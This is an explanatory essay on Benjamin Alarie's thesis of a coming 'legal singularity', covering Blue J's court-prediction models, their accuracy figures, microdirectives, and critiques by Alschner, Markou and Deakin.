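# Benjamin Alarie's thesis of a coming legal singularity

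## What Alarie means by a legal singularity

The legal singularity is a hypothetical future in which technology has removed nearly all uncertainty about what the law requires, so people can find out how it applies to them before they act. Benjamin Alarie, a tax law professor at the University of Toronto, coined the term in a short 2016 article. He and Abdi Aidid, who also teaches law there, argued for the idea at length in the book *The Legal Singularity* (2023). Some legal theorists doubt that any amount of prediction could make law complete. Others fear that a complete and predictable legal order would no longer be the rule of law.

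Alarie came to the idea through a curriculum review. Around 2012, as an associate dean, he led a committee to overhaul a law degree that the faculty had barely changed in 40 years. He reasoned that if the next overhaul was another 40 years away, the new curriculum had to hold up to future changes, and he began to think about Geoffrey Hinton's work on deep learning elsewhere in the university. In the University of Toronto's *The Legal Singularity*, a news feature about the book, he recalls that he then connected machine learning, as a technology of prediction, with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr.'s view that law is all about prediction too.

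In 2015, a year before the article, Alarie founded Blue J with two law faculty colleagues, Anthony Niblett and Albert Yoon. The company began with software that predicts how courts will rule and now sells AI tools for tax research. Alarie is its chief executive. According to the University of Toronto Faculty of Law's *Benjamin Alarie* page, he is on leave from teaching, and thousands of accounting and law firms use the product. Aidid was formerly the company's vice-president of legal research. Alarie thus sells the kind of technology that his thesis favours, which is a reason to look for outside evidence on how well the tools work, though not an objection to the argument itself.

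### Prediction, rules and standards

In "The Path of the Law", an 1897 address whose title Alarie borrowed, Holmes defined the law as the "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". He asked his audience to look at law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for morals and wants to know only what the courts are likely to do to him. In a podcast interview that the accounting firm EY (2024) published, Aidid explains the theory using the example of a house. A person who says "I own this home" may have a deed or a mortgage in mind, but on Holmes's view the statement is a prediction that a court would side with the speaker if somebody challenged them for the house. Clients who ask whether the tax authorities will accept a transaction likewise want to know what will happen rather than hear the details of a doctrine.

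The theory has a well-known weakness, which the philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Judges who ask what the law is are looking for a reason to rule one way, and cannot be trying to forecast their own rulings. Holmes described the position of advisers much better than that of judges. The weakness hardly matters for a tool that helps advisers, but it matters more for Alarie's further claim that a forecast can supply the law where no court has ruled.

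The other starting point is the legal distinction between rules and standards. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, before anyone acts, while a court gives a standard, such as "drive reasonably", its content afterwards. Tax law has plenty of both, and Alarie and Aidid's stock example of a standard is the test for whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. The answer determines who must remit the tax and what the worker may deduct. No single fact settles it. Courts consider who controls the work, who owns the equipment, who stands to profit or lose, and other factors, with no closed list and no set weights. Aidid calls it "a touch and feel test". The parties have to sign a contract and file returns long before a judge might tell them what their relationship was.

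A legislature could replace the standard with a rule that anyone who works more than 30 hours a week for one client is an employee. Everyone could apply that rule immediately, but it would cover a consultant with a single large project and miss a driver who splits 50 hours between two apps. Lawmakers have traditionally had to choose between a rule that is clear but often wrong and a standard that fits the case but is resolved too late to guide anyone. Alarie's thesis is essentially that inexpensive, accurate prediction removes the need to choose.

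### The 2016 article

"The Path of the Law: Towards Legal Singularity" appeared in a symposium issue of the *University of Toronto Law Journal*. Alarie's central claim in the paper is that more data and better methods of inference will "make legal uncertainty obsolete" and bring about "a seamless legal order, universally accessible in real-time" (quoted in Peter Ebenhoch, *Der singularistische Rechtsdämon*, 2023). He argues that people may still dispute the facts, but once they have established them, the legal consequences will be clear.

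Alarie worked out the forecast for tax law, his own field, as a sequence of three transitions. In the first, standards that courts apply afterwards give way to complex rules that taxpayers can query beforehand. The worker example shows how this could happen without new legislation. A firm enters the facts of a proposed engagement, and software trained on past decisions returns the classification a court would probably reach. The legal test is still formally a standard, but for the firm it works like a rule, because its content is available before the contract is signed rather than years later. The rule is too intricate for anyone to write out or memorise, but people can use it by querying the software.

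In the second transition, specifications of tax law become increasingly complete, covering more of the situations that lawmakers and courts have so far left open. In the third, the specification becomes complete and stays in what Alarie calls "positive and normative equilibrium". "Positive" is used in the economist's sense of what is the case, and "normative" refers to what ought to be. The phrase most naturally means that the specification would match both what officials actually do and what people, on reflection, think the law should do, and would keep adjusting as either changed.

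Alarie likens this end state to reflective equilibrium, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls described how a person might arrive at sound moral views by working back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases until they agree. For instance, someone may believe that the best policy is always the one that produces the most welfare, and also that slavery is wrong even where it would produce the most welfare. Because these beliefs conflict, the person amends the principle or reconsiders the judgment, then tests the result against further cases. Alarie applies this process to the legal system, with legal rules in place of principles and the outcomes of cases in place of judgments. Better information about how the rules work in practice lets lawmakers revise them until rules and outcomes agree.

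This picture is attractive but incomplete. Ebenhoch fairly complains that Alarie never explains how the singularity would bring about Rawls's equilibrium, or how a theory of human deliberation carries over to a technical system. In Rawls, the hard part is deciding whether the principle or the judgment should yield when the two conflict. Lawmakers could use a model that learns from past rulings to see that a rule produces odd results, but not to decide whether to change the rule or live with the results. Prediction therefore helps directly with only the positive half of the equilibrium, and the article offers little more than hope for the normative half.

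Tax is also a good place to start. It has unusually many written rules and extensive official guidance. Alarie, McCreight and Tucciarone (2023) point out that under self-assessment, ordinary people need reliable ways to work out what they owe. Ebenhoch questions whether a field so well suited to formal treatment can represent law in general.

### Functional completeness

The article met with enthusiasm and, Alarie told EY, with "a lot of anger in some quarters". He and Aidid spent four years on a fuller defence, a book whose key term is functional completeness. Wolfgang Alschner (2024), in *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?*, quotes the book's definition of the term, which is that the law will be functionally complete in the sense that "practically any legal question will have an instantaneous and just resolution".

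The legal singularity could arrive without a written provision for every possible case, as long as anyone who asks a legal question can get a reliable answer. Judges have been filling gaps in the law for centuries, and their decisions record how they did it. In the EY interview, Alarie describes a model that would learn the pattern from those decisions and work out how "an astute judge" would deal with a situation nobody had foreseen. If this were done well enough, he says, the law would come "close to airtight". The argument depends on Holmes's theory that the law on a point is simply what a court would do. If that is right, a good forecast of the court's decision is as good as a provision and fills the gap.

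The resulting law would be complex. In talks, Alarie likes to hold up part of the US Internal Revenue Code or the Canadian Income Tax Act to show how dense the rules are, and he thinks either "pales in comparison to what complete law would look like". Some of the added law would be microdirectives, which are instructions that a machine generates for one person in one situation. Aidid disagrees with campaigners who want to widen access to justice by simplifying the law. He thinks a complicated economy needs complicated law, and that people instead need a way to find out how it applies to them.

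Along with speed and coverage, the definition includes justice. In a summary of the book for tax professionals, Alarie, McCreight and Tucciarone write that complete law is well designed, striking the right balance among competing policy goals; well defined, so that officials can apply it consistently to particular situations; and well administered, with few errors. Better forecasts of court decisions most obviously help make law well defined. But voters and legislators with perfect information about the courts can still misjudge whether a tax credit strikes the right balance between revenue and emissions, so a legal order could be entirely predictable and still fall short of the book's definition.

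The law could be complete in this sense and still change. The University of Toronto Press table of contents lists a section called "Complete, as in No Gaps – Not Complete, as in Done". People would keep arguing about justice and changing the law, and the answers would change with it. The conference slides *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better* (Aidid and Alarie, 2023) accordingly define the singularity as a future state in which technology facilitates "the *ongoing* functional completeness of the law" (emphasis added).

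"Singularity" is a slightly odd word for Alarie's idea. He told Canadian Lawyer that the book's title plays on the technological singularity, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil foresaw machines that outstrip human intelligence and improve themselves so fast that human life changes beyond recognition, with people and machines eventually merging. Aidid and Alarie treat their own idea as separate. As 3 Geeks and a Law Blog summarises their position, the legal singularity is not "a totalizing event" but concerns what better technology does to law and legal institutions, and it does not depend on a runaway superintelligence. The two ideas are arguably opposites, since nobody can see past Kurzweil's singularity, while Alarie's is a condition in which people can see unusually far. Alschner still finds that "the similarities shine through", and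 he has some grounds, since Aidid and Alarie briefly entertain brain–machine interfaces for judges in the book.

### How much uncertainty would remain

Alarie has stated the thesis much more strongly in some places than in others. The strongest version is in a 2018 TEDx talk, where he said the law would become "a self-referential system that can generate its own answers upon demand". He expected this within the lifetimes of his audience and told them, as Blue J reported his words, "you won't have to worry about legal uncertainty ever again". Ebenhoch reads the 2016 article as making a similarly strong claim and compares it to the demon of Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in the universe and could therefore calculate the whole future.

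By 2023 Alarie was instead describing an "intuition" that law is not a determinate system and that it will never be possible to forecast every case accurately, according to Calum Chace's write-up of his appearance on the London Futurists podcast. But he thinks law can and will become much more determinate than it is now, and that everyone will benefit. He similarly told the University of Toronto that the singularity is best regarded as a process of improvement, not a final destination.

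With this qualification, the thesis no longer requires Laplace's demon. The qualification also fits the book, which puts "practically" before nearly every large claim. But a process of improvement has no endpoint, so it becomes hard to say what would count as reaching the singularity or failing to reach it. A critic who shows that some cases will always be unpredictable has refuted the 2018 talk but not the 2023 position.

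The remaining cases pose a harder problem. If the law is indeterminate in some cases, good judges would disagree about them, and a model would have no settled outcome to predict. Software could still produce an answer, but that answer would be a decision, and its authority could not come from its accuracy as a forecast. Alarie can leave such cases to human judges, as Aidid seems to intend when he tells EY that courts should be kept for "tough, sticky situations", but then the law is incomplete where people most disagree about it. Or he can let the system settle them, in which case completeness would be something lawmakers have to choose and build. Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, reads the book as such a programme of institutional design, not as a prediction. Aidid and Alarie said in 2023 that they were offering a framework for discussion, not a blueprint. Alarie's next book, *Superjustice*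 (2026), written with Samuel Becher, nonetheless moves from legal prediction to the design of institutions.

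## The case that AI prediction would make law better

Aidid and Alarie start *The Legal Singularity* from the premise that legal systems are failing the people who live under them. In Alschner's summary, even in the richest countries most people cannot afford a lawyer, and they cannot understand the law without one. Lawyers also struggle to understand it. Law exists largely so that people can adjust their behaviour to it, and they cannot do that when nobody can say in advance what a vague provision requires.

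### Who gains from uncertainty

Markou, who rejects the legal singularity, reports that Aidid and Alarie also treat uncertainty as a primary source of injustice, because powerful parties can exploit an unclear rule while ordinary people cannot pay for advice about it. For example, a delivery driver whose company classes her as a contractor may believe she is an employee with $8,000 in unpaid overtime. If the law plainly made her an employee, the company would gain little by refusing to pay. Because the test is vague, she has to buy advice and then risk more money on a hearing. She has only one case, while the company has hundreds of drivers and can afford to lose some of the cases they bring.

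Unequal access to legal materials makes this worse. In EY's *Revolutionizing law with AI* (2024), Aidid repeats a scholar's remark that the only limit on Abraham Lincoln as a lawyer was the number of books he could carry on his horse. A small legal clinic that cannot afford a research subscription is similarly limited today. Clients can also rarely tell whether the advice they buy is any good. Aidid and Alarie liken the law to what economists call credence goods, which give the experts who sell them market power because buyers cannot judge their quality.

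### Knowing before acting

Alarie told 3 Geeks and a Law Blog that the cost of predicting legal outcomes will "essentially vanish" because computing is getting cheaper, more legal material is digital and the algorithms keep improving. The driver and the company could then both find out how a court would probably classify her before she signs the contract. Aidid and Alarie use the term universal legal literacy for the general condition in which everyone can find out and understand their legal position.

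Understanding is the harder part, since a driver who is given a figure of 85% still does not know why she would win. Alschner was surprised that a book published in 2023 had so little on large language models, which he thinks may do more for universal legal literacy than anything before them. A chatbot can explain an answer in ordinary language and answer follow-up questions. Aidid, however, expects lawyers to benefit long before the public. If research takes less time, lawyers can charge each client less and serve more clients, moving the business "from margin to volume".

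Markou accepts that legal systems are expensive, slow and unequal, but thinks this remedy would make the inequality worse. He considers access to the procurement processes, vendor relationships and data partnerships behind a prediction system even less equal than access to the courts. His objection is about who controls the system. The driver might get a cheap and helpful answer from it and still have no say over which cases it learned from or who checks it. That seems right, but for someone who currently gets no answer at all, it is a reason to govern the vendors and not obviously a reason to go without the tool.

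### How a shared forecast settles disputes

AI prediction should also keep many disputes out of court. In an invented example, a taxpayer has paid $100,000 that she thinks she did not owe, and the tax authority refuses to refund it. A trial would cost each side $15,000, whoever wins. The taxpayer puts her chance of winning at 70%, so she expects a trial to bring her $70,000 on average, minus $15,000 in costs, and she will settle for no less than $55,000. The authority puts her chance at 30%, so it expects a trial to cost it $30,000 on average, plus its own $15,000 in costs, and it will offer no more than $45,000. No settlement satisfies both, so they go to trial and spend $30,000 in combined costs.

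Now suppose both sides accept a forecast that gives the taxpayer a 60% chance. Her minimum falls to $45,000 ($60,000 less $15,000), and the authority's maximum rises to $75,000 ($60,000 plus $15,000). Any refund between those amounts leaves both sides better off than a trial would.

Economists have used this model of litigation since the 1970s. If *p* is the taxpayer's estimate of her chance, *q* the authority's estimate of the same chance, *J* the amount at stake and *C* the two sides' combined costs, there is room for a settlement when

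(*p* − *q*) × *J* ≤ *C*.

In the example, the gap of 40 percentage points between the parties' estimates is worth $40,000, which is more than the $30,000 in costs. To settle, they need to bring their estimates within 30 points of each other. If the dispute were over $10 million and the combined costs were $300,000, they would have to agree to within three points, so a trusted forecast is most useful where a lot of money is at stake.

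A forecast can help the two sides settle even if it is wrong. If both had accepted a mistaken 40%, they could still have settled for between $25,000 and $55,000, though the taxpayer would probably have got less than her case was worth. A high settlement rate is therefore poor evidence that a tool is accurate. The model also depends on the tax authority being free to settle based on the odds of winning in court. The US Internal Revenue Service can do so in its appeals process, but Canadian courts have held that their tax authority must assess according to the facts and the law, and may not simply split the difference.

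The driver with the $8,000 claim benefits less from prediction than the taxpayer does. If her trial would also cost $15,000 and she has to bear her own costs, even a forecast of certain victory gives her no leverage, because the company knows she would lose money by suing. For claims like hers, the argument works only if both forecasts and decisions are cheap.

### Courts of people and machines

Aidid and Alarie foresee cheaper legal decisions. Their chapter on judges starts with tools for legal research, the exchange of evidence before trial, and fact-finding. For the long run, they imagine a "collaborative network populated by humans, humans with AI, and pure AI systems". Alschner reads this as a replacement for today's judiciary. Some parts of the network would be fully automatic, others would pool the judgment of many people, and together they would issue millions of decisions.

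Judges would spend less time working out what the law is and more on what it should be. Aidid and Alarie present this as a benefit in their 2023 slides, where they predict that judging will become "more normative and policy-oriented". Anyone who thinks unelected judges should leave policy to legislatures will see it as a drawback.

3 Geeks and a Law Blog reports that Alarie and Aidid want people involved in courts and arbitration "for a significant period of time", even once the public trusts algorithms. They want people to audit the machines' decisions, which would catch errors early and help developers improve the systems. They also think that law deals with deeply human questions, and that people have to supply its notions of mercy, fairness, empathy and procedural justice. The argument from auditing weakens as the machines improve, but the argument from mercy doesn't, because someone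 who asks a court for mercy arguably wants a person to grant it, however accurate the software is. If Alarie means the argument from mercy seriously, it supports a permanent limit on automation and not just a long transition.

On bias, Aidid and Alarie distinguish faults in the technology, such as a model built without some crucial data, from faults in society that the technology magnifies, as when racially biased arrest records feed predictive policing. They argue that the social faults need fixing at their source, and that developers should not treat them as technical problems to solve by adjusting the data. But until someone fixes the source, a person facing a biased court will get an accurate forecast that she is likely to lose, and she will settle for less. Their best reply is to compare AI prediction with existing courts. According to Markou, they cite studies of misclassification in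 US federal courts as evidence that ordinary legal reasoning already produces predictable injustices, particularly for women and people of colour.

### Microdirectives

The most ambitious part of the argument is that lawmakers could change the law itself if they knew that machines would handle the complexity. Aidid and Alarie take this idea from *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), by Anthony Casey, then at the University of Chicago, and Anthony Niblett, who co-founded Blue J with Alarie. The paper describes a legislature that enacts only a broad goal, which machines translate into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". When a person faces a legal choice, the machine picks the command that fits the situation and sends it to them. This command, called a microdirective, is as clear as a rule and fits the circumstances as closely as a standard.

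Aidid and Alarie apply this to speed limits. A posted limit of 100 km/h applies to every driver in all weather. A dynamic limit would change with the traffic, and a microdirective would also account for the driver's experience. On a wet evening, a newly licensed driver's dashboard might show 75, while that of a driver with a clean 20-year record might show 90. Neither driver would have to guess what a court would later consider reasonable.

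Such a system has to predict which speed best serves the goal, monitor the road and the driver to know which situation has arisen, and communicate the result in time. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *Self-Driving Contracts*, find an early version of this in car insurance. Some insurers set premiums using a device in the car that records how fast, how far and when the customer drives, and how they brake. Under a more advanced contract, the driver would receive instructions while driving. Casey and Niblett expect public law to change more slowly than contracts, because people are warier of constant monitoring by the government than of a device they accept in return for a discount. They think the central challenge for the law of such contracts is who supplies the software and who governs the suppliers, a concern close to Markou's worry about vendors.

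The speed limit example is persuasive partly because it avoids the difficult task of predicting legal decisions. Alschner points out that the software would be forecasting traffic, for which data is plentiful, complete and observable. Data about legal disputes often has none of these qualities. Even if software could predict crashes well enough to set good speed limits, that would be little evidence that it could predict how judges will rule.

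Lawmakers would also still have to make the political choice. Slower traffic means fewer injuries but longer journeys, so the software cannot set a speed limit until someone specifies how much delay is acceptable to prevent one injury. Legislatures now make that trade-off without having to state it. Stating it could improve debate, or it could make legislators afraid to vote for the bill.

### Law's alignment problem

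In computer science, the "alignment problem" is the risk that an AI system will act against the intentions and values of the people who built it. A common example is a system told to make as many paperclips as possible, which uses up the world's resources and destroys humanity. Aidid and Alarie argue that law has its own alignment problem because legal rules can stop matching what society needs and values, particularly when society is changing quickly. For instance, the tests for who counts as an employee are older than app-based work.

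On this view, better information would help legislators close the gap. Before enacting something like the 30-hour rule for employees, they could test it on thousands of real working arrangements and see which workers it would misclassify, which would be better than finding out from lawsuits. This is one of the less developed parts of the book, and Alschner says that the chapter on government "only begins to scratch the surface".

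The analogy can also count against the proposal. The paperclip system does damage by pursuing a badly chosen goal very effectively. When people apply vague law loosely, a police officer or judge can ignore a provision that makes no sense in the case at hand. If a legislature gave a microdirective system the wrong balance between delay and injury, the system would apply the mistake to every driver on every road. The system might also reveal the mistake sooner, and lawmakers could correct it everywhere at once, so the harm would depend largely on how quickly they respond.

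Aidid and Alarie expect lawyers to benefit from these changes, and forecast in their slides that lawyering will become "more pervasive" and demand more creativity. Alschner starts from the same premises but sees little use for traditional lawyers or judges if everyone can look up a fully specified law. Perhaps even clients would be unnecessary, since a factory could adjust its emissions automatically to rules that government software enforces. Both forecasts may hold at different times. While people still need someone to act for them, cheaper advice should bring in clients who now go without, but that demand would last only as long as some legal work still required a lawyer.

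### From forecasts to institutions

The book was already in production when ChatGPT came out, and Harrison, in *Book Review*, notes that it discusses the chatbot in an afterword. In *From legal scarcity to legal abundance*, an interview with the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, Alarie says that ChatGPT "made so many of the criticisms seem quaint", because computers then did things that critics had called impossible. That is a fair reply to objections about what machines can do, but better technology gives critics no reason to drop the objection that a fully predictable legal order would be a bad one.

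Alarie's later work, written with Samuel Becher of the City University of Hong Kong, largely assumes that the legal singularity is feasible and considers how institutions should prepare. *LexOptima* (2025) proposes a system that uses data and algorithms supplied by communities to generate "context-aware law" and personalised legal services in real time. The article lists data privacy, opaque algorithms and resistance from incumbents among the obstacles, and calls for robust human oversight.

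This adds to the 2023 book by addressing who would specify the law. Communities would take a larger part in making it, rather than leave it to a central authority or a vendor. But this fits poorly with the "seamless legal order" that Alarie described in 2016, because two communities could generate different law on the same point. Somebody would still have to decide which law applied to a person who lives in one community and works in the other.

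Becher and Alarie's "Legal Order in the Age of AI Agents" (2026) concerns software that carries out tasks, such as making purchases, with little supervision. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argue that agents could widen access to legal knowledge and shift the legal profession from resolving disputes to preventing them. An agent helping a company draft a driver's contract, for example, might warn before anyone signs that a court would treat the driver as an employee. Becher and Alarie also describe an "algorithmic constitutionalism", in which AI systems embed and enforce constitutional norms that courts alone used to interpret. This last idea is far from Holmes's view of law as a prediction of what courts will do, because where an agent enforces a norm directly, there may be no ruling to predict. They conclude that whether agents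 serve the public interest depends on how people design them.

*Superjustice*, which Oxford University Press published in the summer of 2026, gathers these ideas into a general programme. The legal theorist Lawrence Solum recommended it that November. According to the description that Solum (2026) reproduces in *Legal Theory Bookworm*, the book proposes a move from centralised, one-size-fits-all law to a system that responds to individual circumstances "while maintaining fairness". Becher and Alarie call their framework CRISPR-J, for cost-effective, rapid, inclusive, smart, predictive and resilient justice. Prediction was the whole argument in 2016 and is now one of six elements. The book also covers legal education, professional roles and "hybrid decentralized governance".

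Some law is already personalised. Income tax depends on a person's earnings and dependants, and many places set special limits for new drivers. Becher and Alarie would personalise far more of the law, and in much finer detail.

They also claim, more broadly, that justice could go from scarce to abundant. Courts have backlogs and legal services are unaffordable largely because both depend on the time of trained people, so if software can do most of that work, the shortage should ease. This is plausible for advice, drafting and routine decisions. It is less clear for the courts as a whole, because people who can bring a claim for almost nothing will bring more claims, and some disputes will still need a judge. Abundant justice also cannot create more of what the parties are disputing. In the tax example, a trusted forecast saves the parties $30,000 in costs, but they still have only $100,000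 to divide.

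## Whether prediction can make the law complete

A forecast can fill a gap in the law only if it is reliable, and Alarie's thesis depends on reliable forecasts for nearly every legal question. Researchers were using machine learning to predict judgments as early as 1974, according to COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law. Alarie's best evidence comes from Blue J, which applied the method to one tax question after another and published many of its predictions.

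### How Blue J's first models worked

The early models were supervised classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Griffin and Alarie (2022) explain how the company built them in *Using Machine Learning to Crack the Tax Code*. Staff picked a question that depends on many facts and has no clear rule, such as whether a worker is an employee. Legal researchers read the decided cases and recorded the relevant facts and result of each as structured data. Data scientists tried several models on these data and chose one that predicted well and fitted lawyers' intuitions. A user could then enter the facts of a new case and get the likely outcome with a probability.

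The user could also change one fact and see how far the probability moved. In an article for Bloomberg Tax, Alarie does this for the economic substance doctrine, under which a US taxpayer gets no tax benefit from a transaction unless it meaningfully changes their economic position and has a substantial purpose besides saving tax. In one real case, a man leased printing masters for stamps. The masters were supposedly worth over $280,000 but brought in $14 in two years, and he claimed nearly $50,000 in losses and credits. The model gave a 92% probability that the deal lacked economic substance. Tax lawyers know that profit matters in such cases but would struggle to say how much. When Alarie changed the facts so that the stamps could have made a profit, the probability fell to 77%.

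### What the accuracy figures show

Griffin and Alarie report that the models agree with the courts 94.7% of the time on average, and at least 90% of the time on every US tax issue the company had released. They tested the models on cases held back from training, which is the right method because a model can score well on cases it has already seen just by fitting details peculiar to them. But they don't say how many cases they held back.

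Tax Notes, which published Blue J's column, reports a 97% agreement rate for worker classification "over the entire database of decisions", which suggests that the figure includes the cases the model learned from. An older study, *Neural Network Analysis of the Employee Classification Problem for Tax Purposes*, used rulings by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from 1988 to 1993. Its success rate was 97.2% on the sample data but dropped to 91.4% in a second test.

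Other researchers have got similar results on this question. Englebrecht, Bisping and Hanke built a model that correctly classifies 96.6% of judicial decisions from 1980 to 2005, and the neural network in *Determining Worker Type from Legal Text Data Using Machine Learning* was right 91.5% of the time. For a rough baseline, the US Department of Labor's *Decisional Shortcuts and Selection Effects* (2020) found that judges ruled the worker an independent contractor in 38% of 747 federal court opinions, so always guessing the opposite would have been right about 62% of the time. Those were employment cases, not tax cases, but the models beat that baseline by enough to suggest that worker classification is predictable once somebody has coded the facts.

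On other questions, the baseline accounts for nearly all of the accuracy. Taxpayers sometimes try to assign income they have earned to a related person or company. Griffin and Alarie say that only 5.8% of the rulings on assigning income from services allowed it, so a lawyer who always said "no" would have been right 94.2% of the time.

The book's main proof of concept is the economic substance doctrine, for which Markou reports an accuracy above 90%. *Predicting Economic Substance Cases with Machine Learning* (Alarie and Aidid, 2020) had already covered the doctrine. Alarie's piece for Bloomberg Tax mentions "hundreds of cases" but gives no accuracy figure, held-back sample or baseline. The baseline matters because if the government won 85% of these cases, for example, a model with 90% accuracy would avoid only a third of the mistakes a lawyer would make by always betting on the government.

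Predictions about undecided cases are a better test, since nobody can fit a model to a ruling that doesn't exist yet. *The Rise of the Robotic Tax Analyst* (Alarie 2023) reviews Blue J's ten columns from 2022. Two made no explicit prediction, usually because the facts were too uncertain. Of the eight predictions in the other columns, six were right and two were still awaiting a result. The record is good but short, and a method that is right 80% of the time would get all six right about one time in four. Blue J also chose the cases, and some had already been decided when the column appeared.

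None of these figures accounts for the difficulty litigants face when the facts are disputed. Blue J's models predict from assumed facts, and their training data come from judgments, in which the judge has already decided whom to believe and has reason to stress whatever supports the result. Before a trial, the delivery driver and her company may disagree about whether she was really free to turn down jobs. This problem affects the whole field. Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on legal judgment prediction in 2023 and concluded that only about 7% of them really predicted court decisions. In an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights, Medvedeva and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 75%, but only 58% to 68% when they used past cases to predict later ones.

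### Soft and hard predictability

Alschner argues that even an excellent statistical model would provide the wrong kind of predictability. A good lawyer offers what he calls soft predictability, a best guess at how a court will decide. The legal singularity is supposed to bring hard predictability, or certainty, because the law would be fully specified. Machine learning produces probabilities, so it offers a better version of soft predictability.

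Blue J's forecasts fit this description. TaxProf Blog's *Blue J Predicts With 86 Percent Confidence Debt-Equity Decision in Tribune Media* (2022) and the earlier headlines it lists give confidence levels of 68%, 74%, 77%, 86% and 95%. The average is 80%, so if the model's confidence is justified, about one in five of these predictions should fail. Better software could reduce the failures only up to a point. A Blue J column on economic substance acknowledges that the case law "is often internally inconsistent", and if two judges would decide the same facts differently, no model can be right about both.

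Unlike statistical models, logic-based systems, including the "rules as code" projects in which governments translate legislation into executable programs, give a definite answer every time. Alschner is surprised that the book pays them so little attention, but he understands why. Writing logical rules for messy areas of law is laborious and often impossible, whereas statistical models work well there. Aidid and Alarie want the certainty of logical rules and the coverage of statistical models, but neither approach provides both.

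How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for. A company deciding how to draft a contract can work with a 95% chance, and the parties to a lawsuit can settle on the basis of a 60% one. But a taxpayer who learns that she has a 68% chance of winning still doesn't know what the law requires of her. A tax authority could give her certainty by promising to accept whatever the software predicts, but her certainty would then come from the promise, which would in effect be a new rule. Alschner doesn't think his distinctions undermine the book's ultimate argument, but they do seem to undermine the idea that prediction alone could complete the law.

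### When a court changes the law

Simon Deakin, a law professor at Cambridge, and Christopher Markou make a different objection, that courts change legal concepts as they apply them. *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity* (2020) compares Alarie's project with the legal expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, whose developers tried to turn legal rules into formal logic. Those systems failed largely because the developers underestimated the task's complexity and ignored law's social context. Deakin and Markou think that a term like "reasonableness" takes its meaning partly from the disputes in which courts apply it, so software that treats the meaning as fixed would stop the law from developing.

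Markou and Deakin (2019) also use worker classification as their example when they argue, in *Ex Machina Lex*, that a functionally complete legal system is "a mirage". In *Evolutionary Interpretation*, Deakin and Markou (2022) compare legal development to backpropagation, the process by which a neural network learns. An algorithm works backwards from each error and adjusts the network to reduce it. Appeals and repeated litigation correct the law's mistakes in a similar way, so they think machine learning may help to explain how law develops over time. But deciding an individual case also requires reasoning forwards from precedents to facts that have not come up before, and they think machine learning is unlikely to capture this well.

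Suppose that courts in older employment cases considered whether the company set the worker's hours. A delivery app sets no hours, but gives the best jobs to drivers who are often available. A court might reasonably decide that ranking drivers this way is a form of control. A classifier whose data don't include ranking would probably predict that a driver is a contractor, since she chooses her own hours.

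Sometimes a court replaces an entire legal test. In *Dynamex* (2018), the California Supreme Court adopted a presumption, for some employment purposes, that workers are employees unless the company satisfies a three-part test. Lawyers immediately knew that many older decisions no longer settled the question. A statistical model would treat the ruling as one more case among hundreds. Markou quotes the computer scientist Reuben Binns as saying that in machine learning, "fresh data adds to, but does not overrule the model globally".

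Blue J's practical answer, according to Griffin and Alarie, is to have staff examine every new ruling that contradicts a model to see whether it is an outlier or a change in the law, and adjust the model if necessary. This should work well after a ruling like *Dynamex*. But part of the objection still holds, because lawyers have to recognise the change before the software can reflect it, and the procedure would not have predicted it.

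People can also change the conduct the law governs by using the forecasts. Griffin and Alarie calculate that when Uber let drivers set their own fares and deal directly with passengers, a driver who made full use of this became 23% more likely to count as a contractor for federal tax. A healthcare stipend cut the likelihood by 32%. Other companies can draft their contracts accordingly. But if every company adds the clauses that used to distinguish genuine contractors, those clauses will no longer do so, and judges may start to discount them. The old cases would then be a poor guide to the new ones, partly because the model had predicted well enough for companies to rely on it.

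Aidid and Alarie reply to such critics that legal software starts from the same "building blocks" as a lawyer, since both apply established rules to established facts. Markou answered in 2026 that the issue is how people connect, argue about and revise the building blocks, not the blocks themselves. He thinks a system without this process would no longer produce law. The book's reply is reasonable against anyone who believes legal reasoning has a mysterious essence, but it does little to resolve the driver's case, which is hard because no rule about ranking is established yet.

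Part of Deakin and Markou's objection is weaker now than it was in 2022, though. They attributed forward-looking reasoning to the "generative power of natural language", and language models have much of that power. Given the facts about the app, a current model can easily suggest that ranking is a form of control and cite the precedents for and against. It may not be able to predict which argument a particular court will accept, but good lawyers often can't either.

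### Where new precedents would come from

If forecasts lead most parties to settle, courts will decide fewer cases and the models will have less to learn from. *The law is a promising area for AI*, Chace's account of a podcast interview with Alarie, mentions this fall in trials and suggests that it might be offset by more strategic litigation, in which people choose their cases carefully to push the law in a direction they favour.

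Suppose 100 driver cases now go to trial each year, and the parties in the 80 clearest start settling because they trust a forecast of the outcome. The other 20 are close cases, and rulings in close cases are more informative than routine ones, so less than 80% of the information would be lost. But settlements are usually private, so the model would get no data from the 80 settled cases, and nobody would notice if judges had begun to see such cases differently.

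In 1976 the economists William Landes and Richard Posner compared precedents to a stock of capital that loses value as circumstances change. On this view, a shortage of precedents should partly correct itself, because as precedents go out of date, the parties disagree more about their chances, more of them go to trial, and the courts produce new precedents. Shared forecasts could prevent this, because two sides who trust the same outdated forecast will agree about their chances and settle anyway.

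Strategic litigation would help, but the litigants would be an unusual group. The company with hundreds of drivers can settle the cases that look bad for it and take its best one to trial. A driver with an $8,000 claim has no reason to pay for a precedent that will mostly benefit other people. A union might pay, or the state could, as the Australian Taxation Office already does when it funds test cases to clarify tax law. A legal system that relied on forecasts would probably need similar funding on a larger scale, and would have to try some cases that the parties could have settled.

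### From predicted outcomes to generated answers

Alarie told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that the criticisms now "seem quaint" and that many of them had been "empirical questions". Language models did change his company. VentureBeat reports that the predictive product had stalled at about $2 million in yearly revenue. Customers loved it when it covered their problem but quickly abandoned it when it didn't. Alarie told VentureBeat that answering every tax research question was "the holy grail", but the old technology could not do it.

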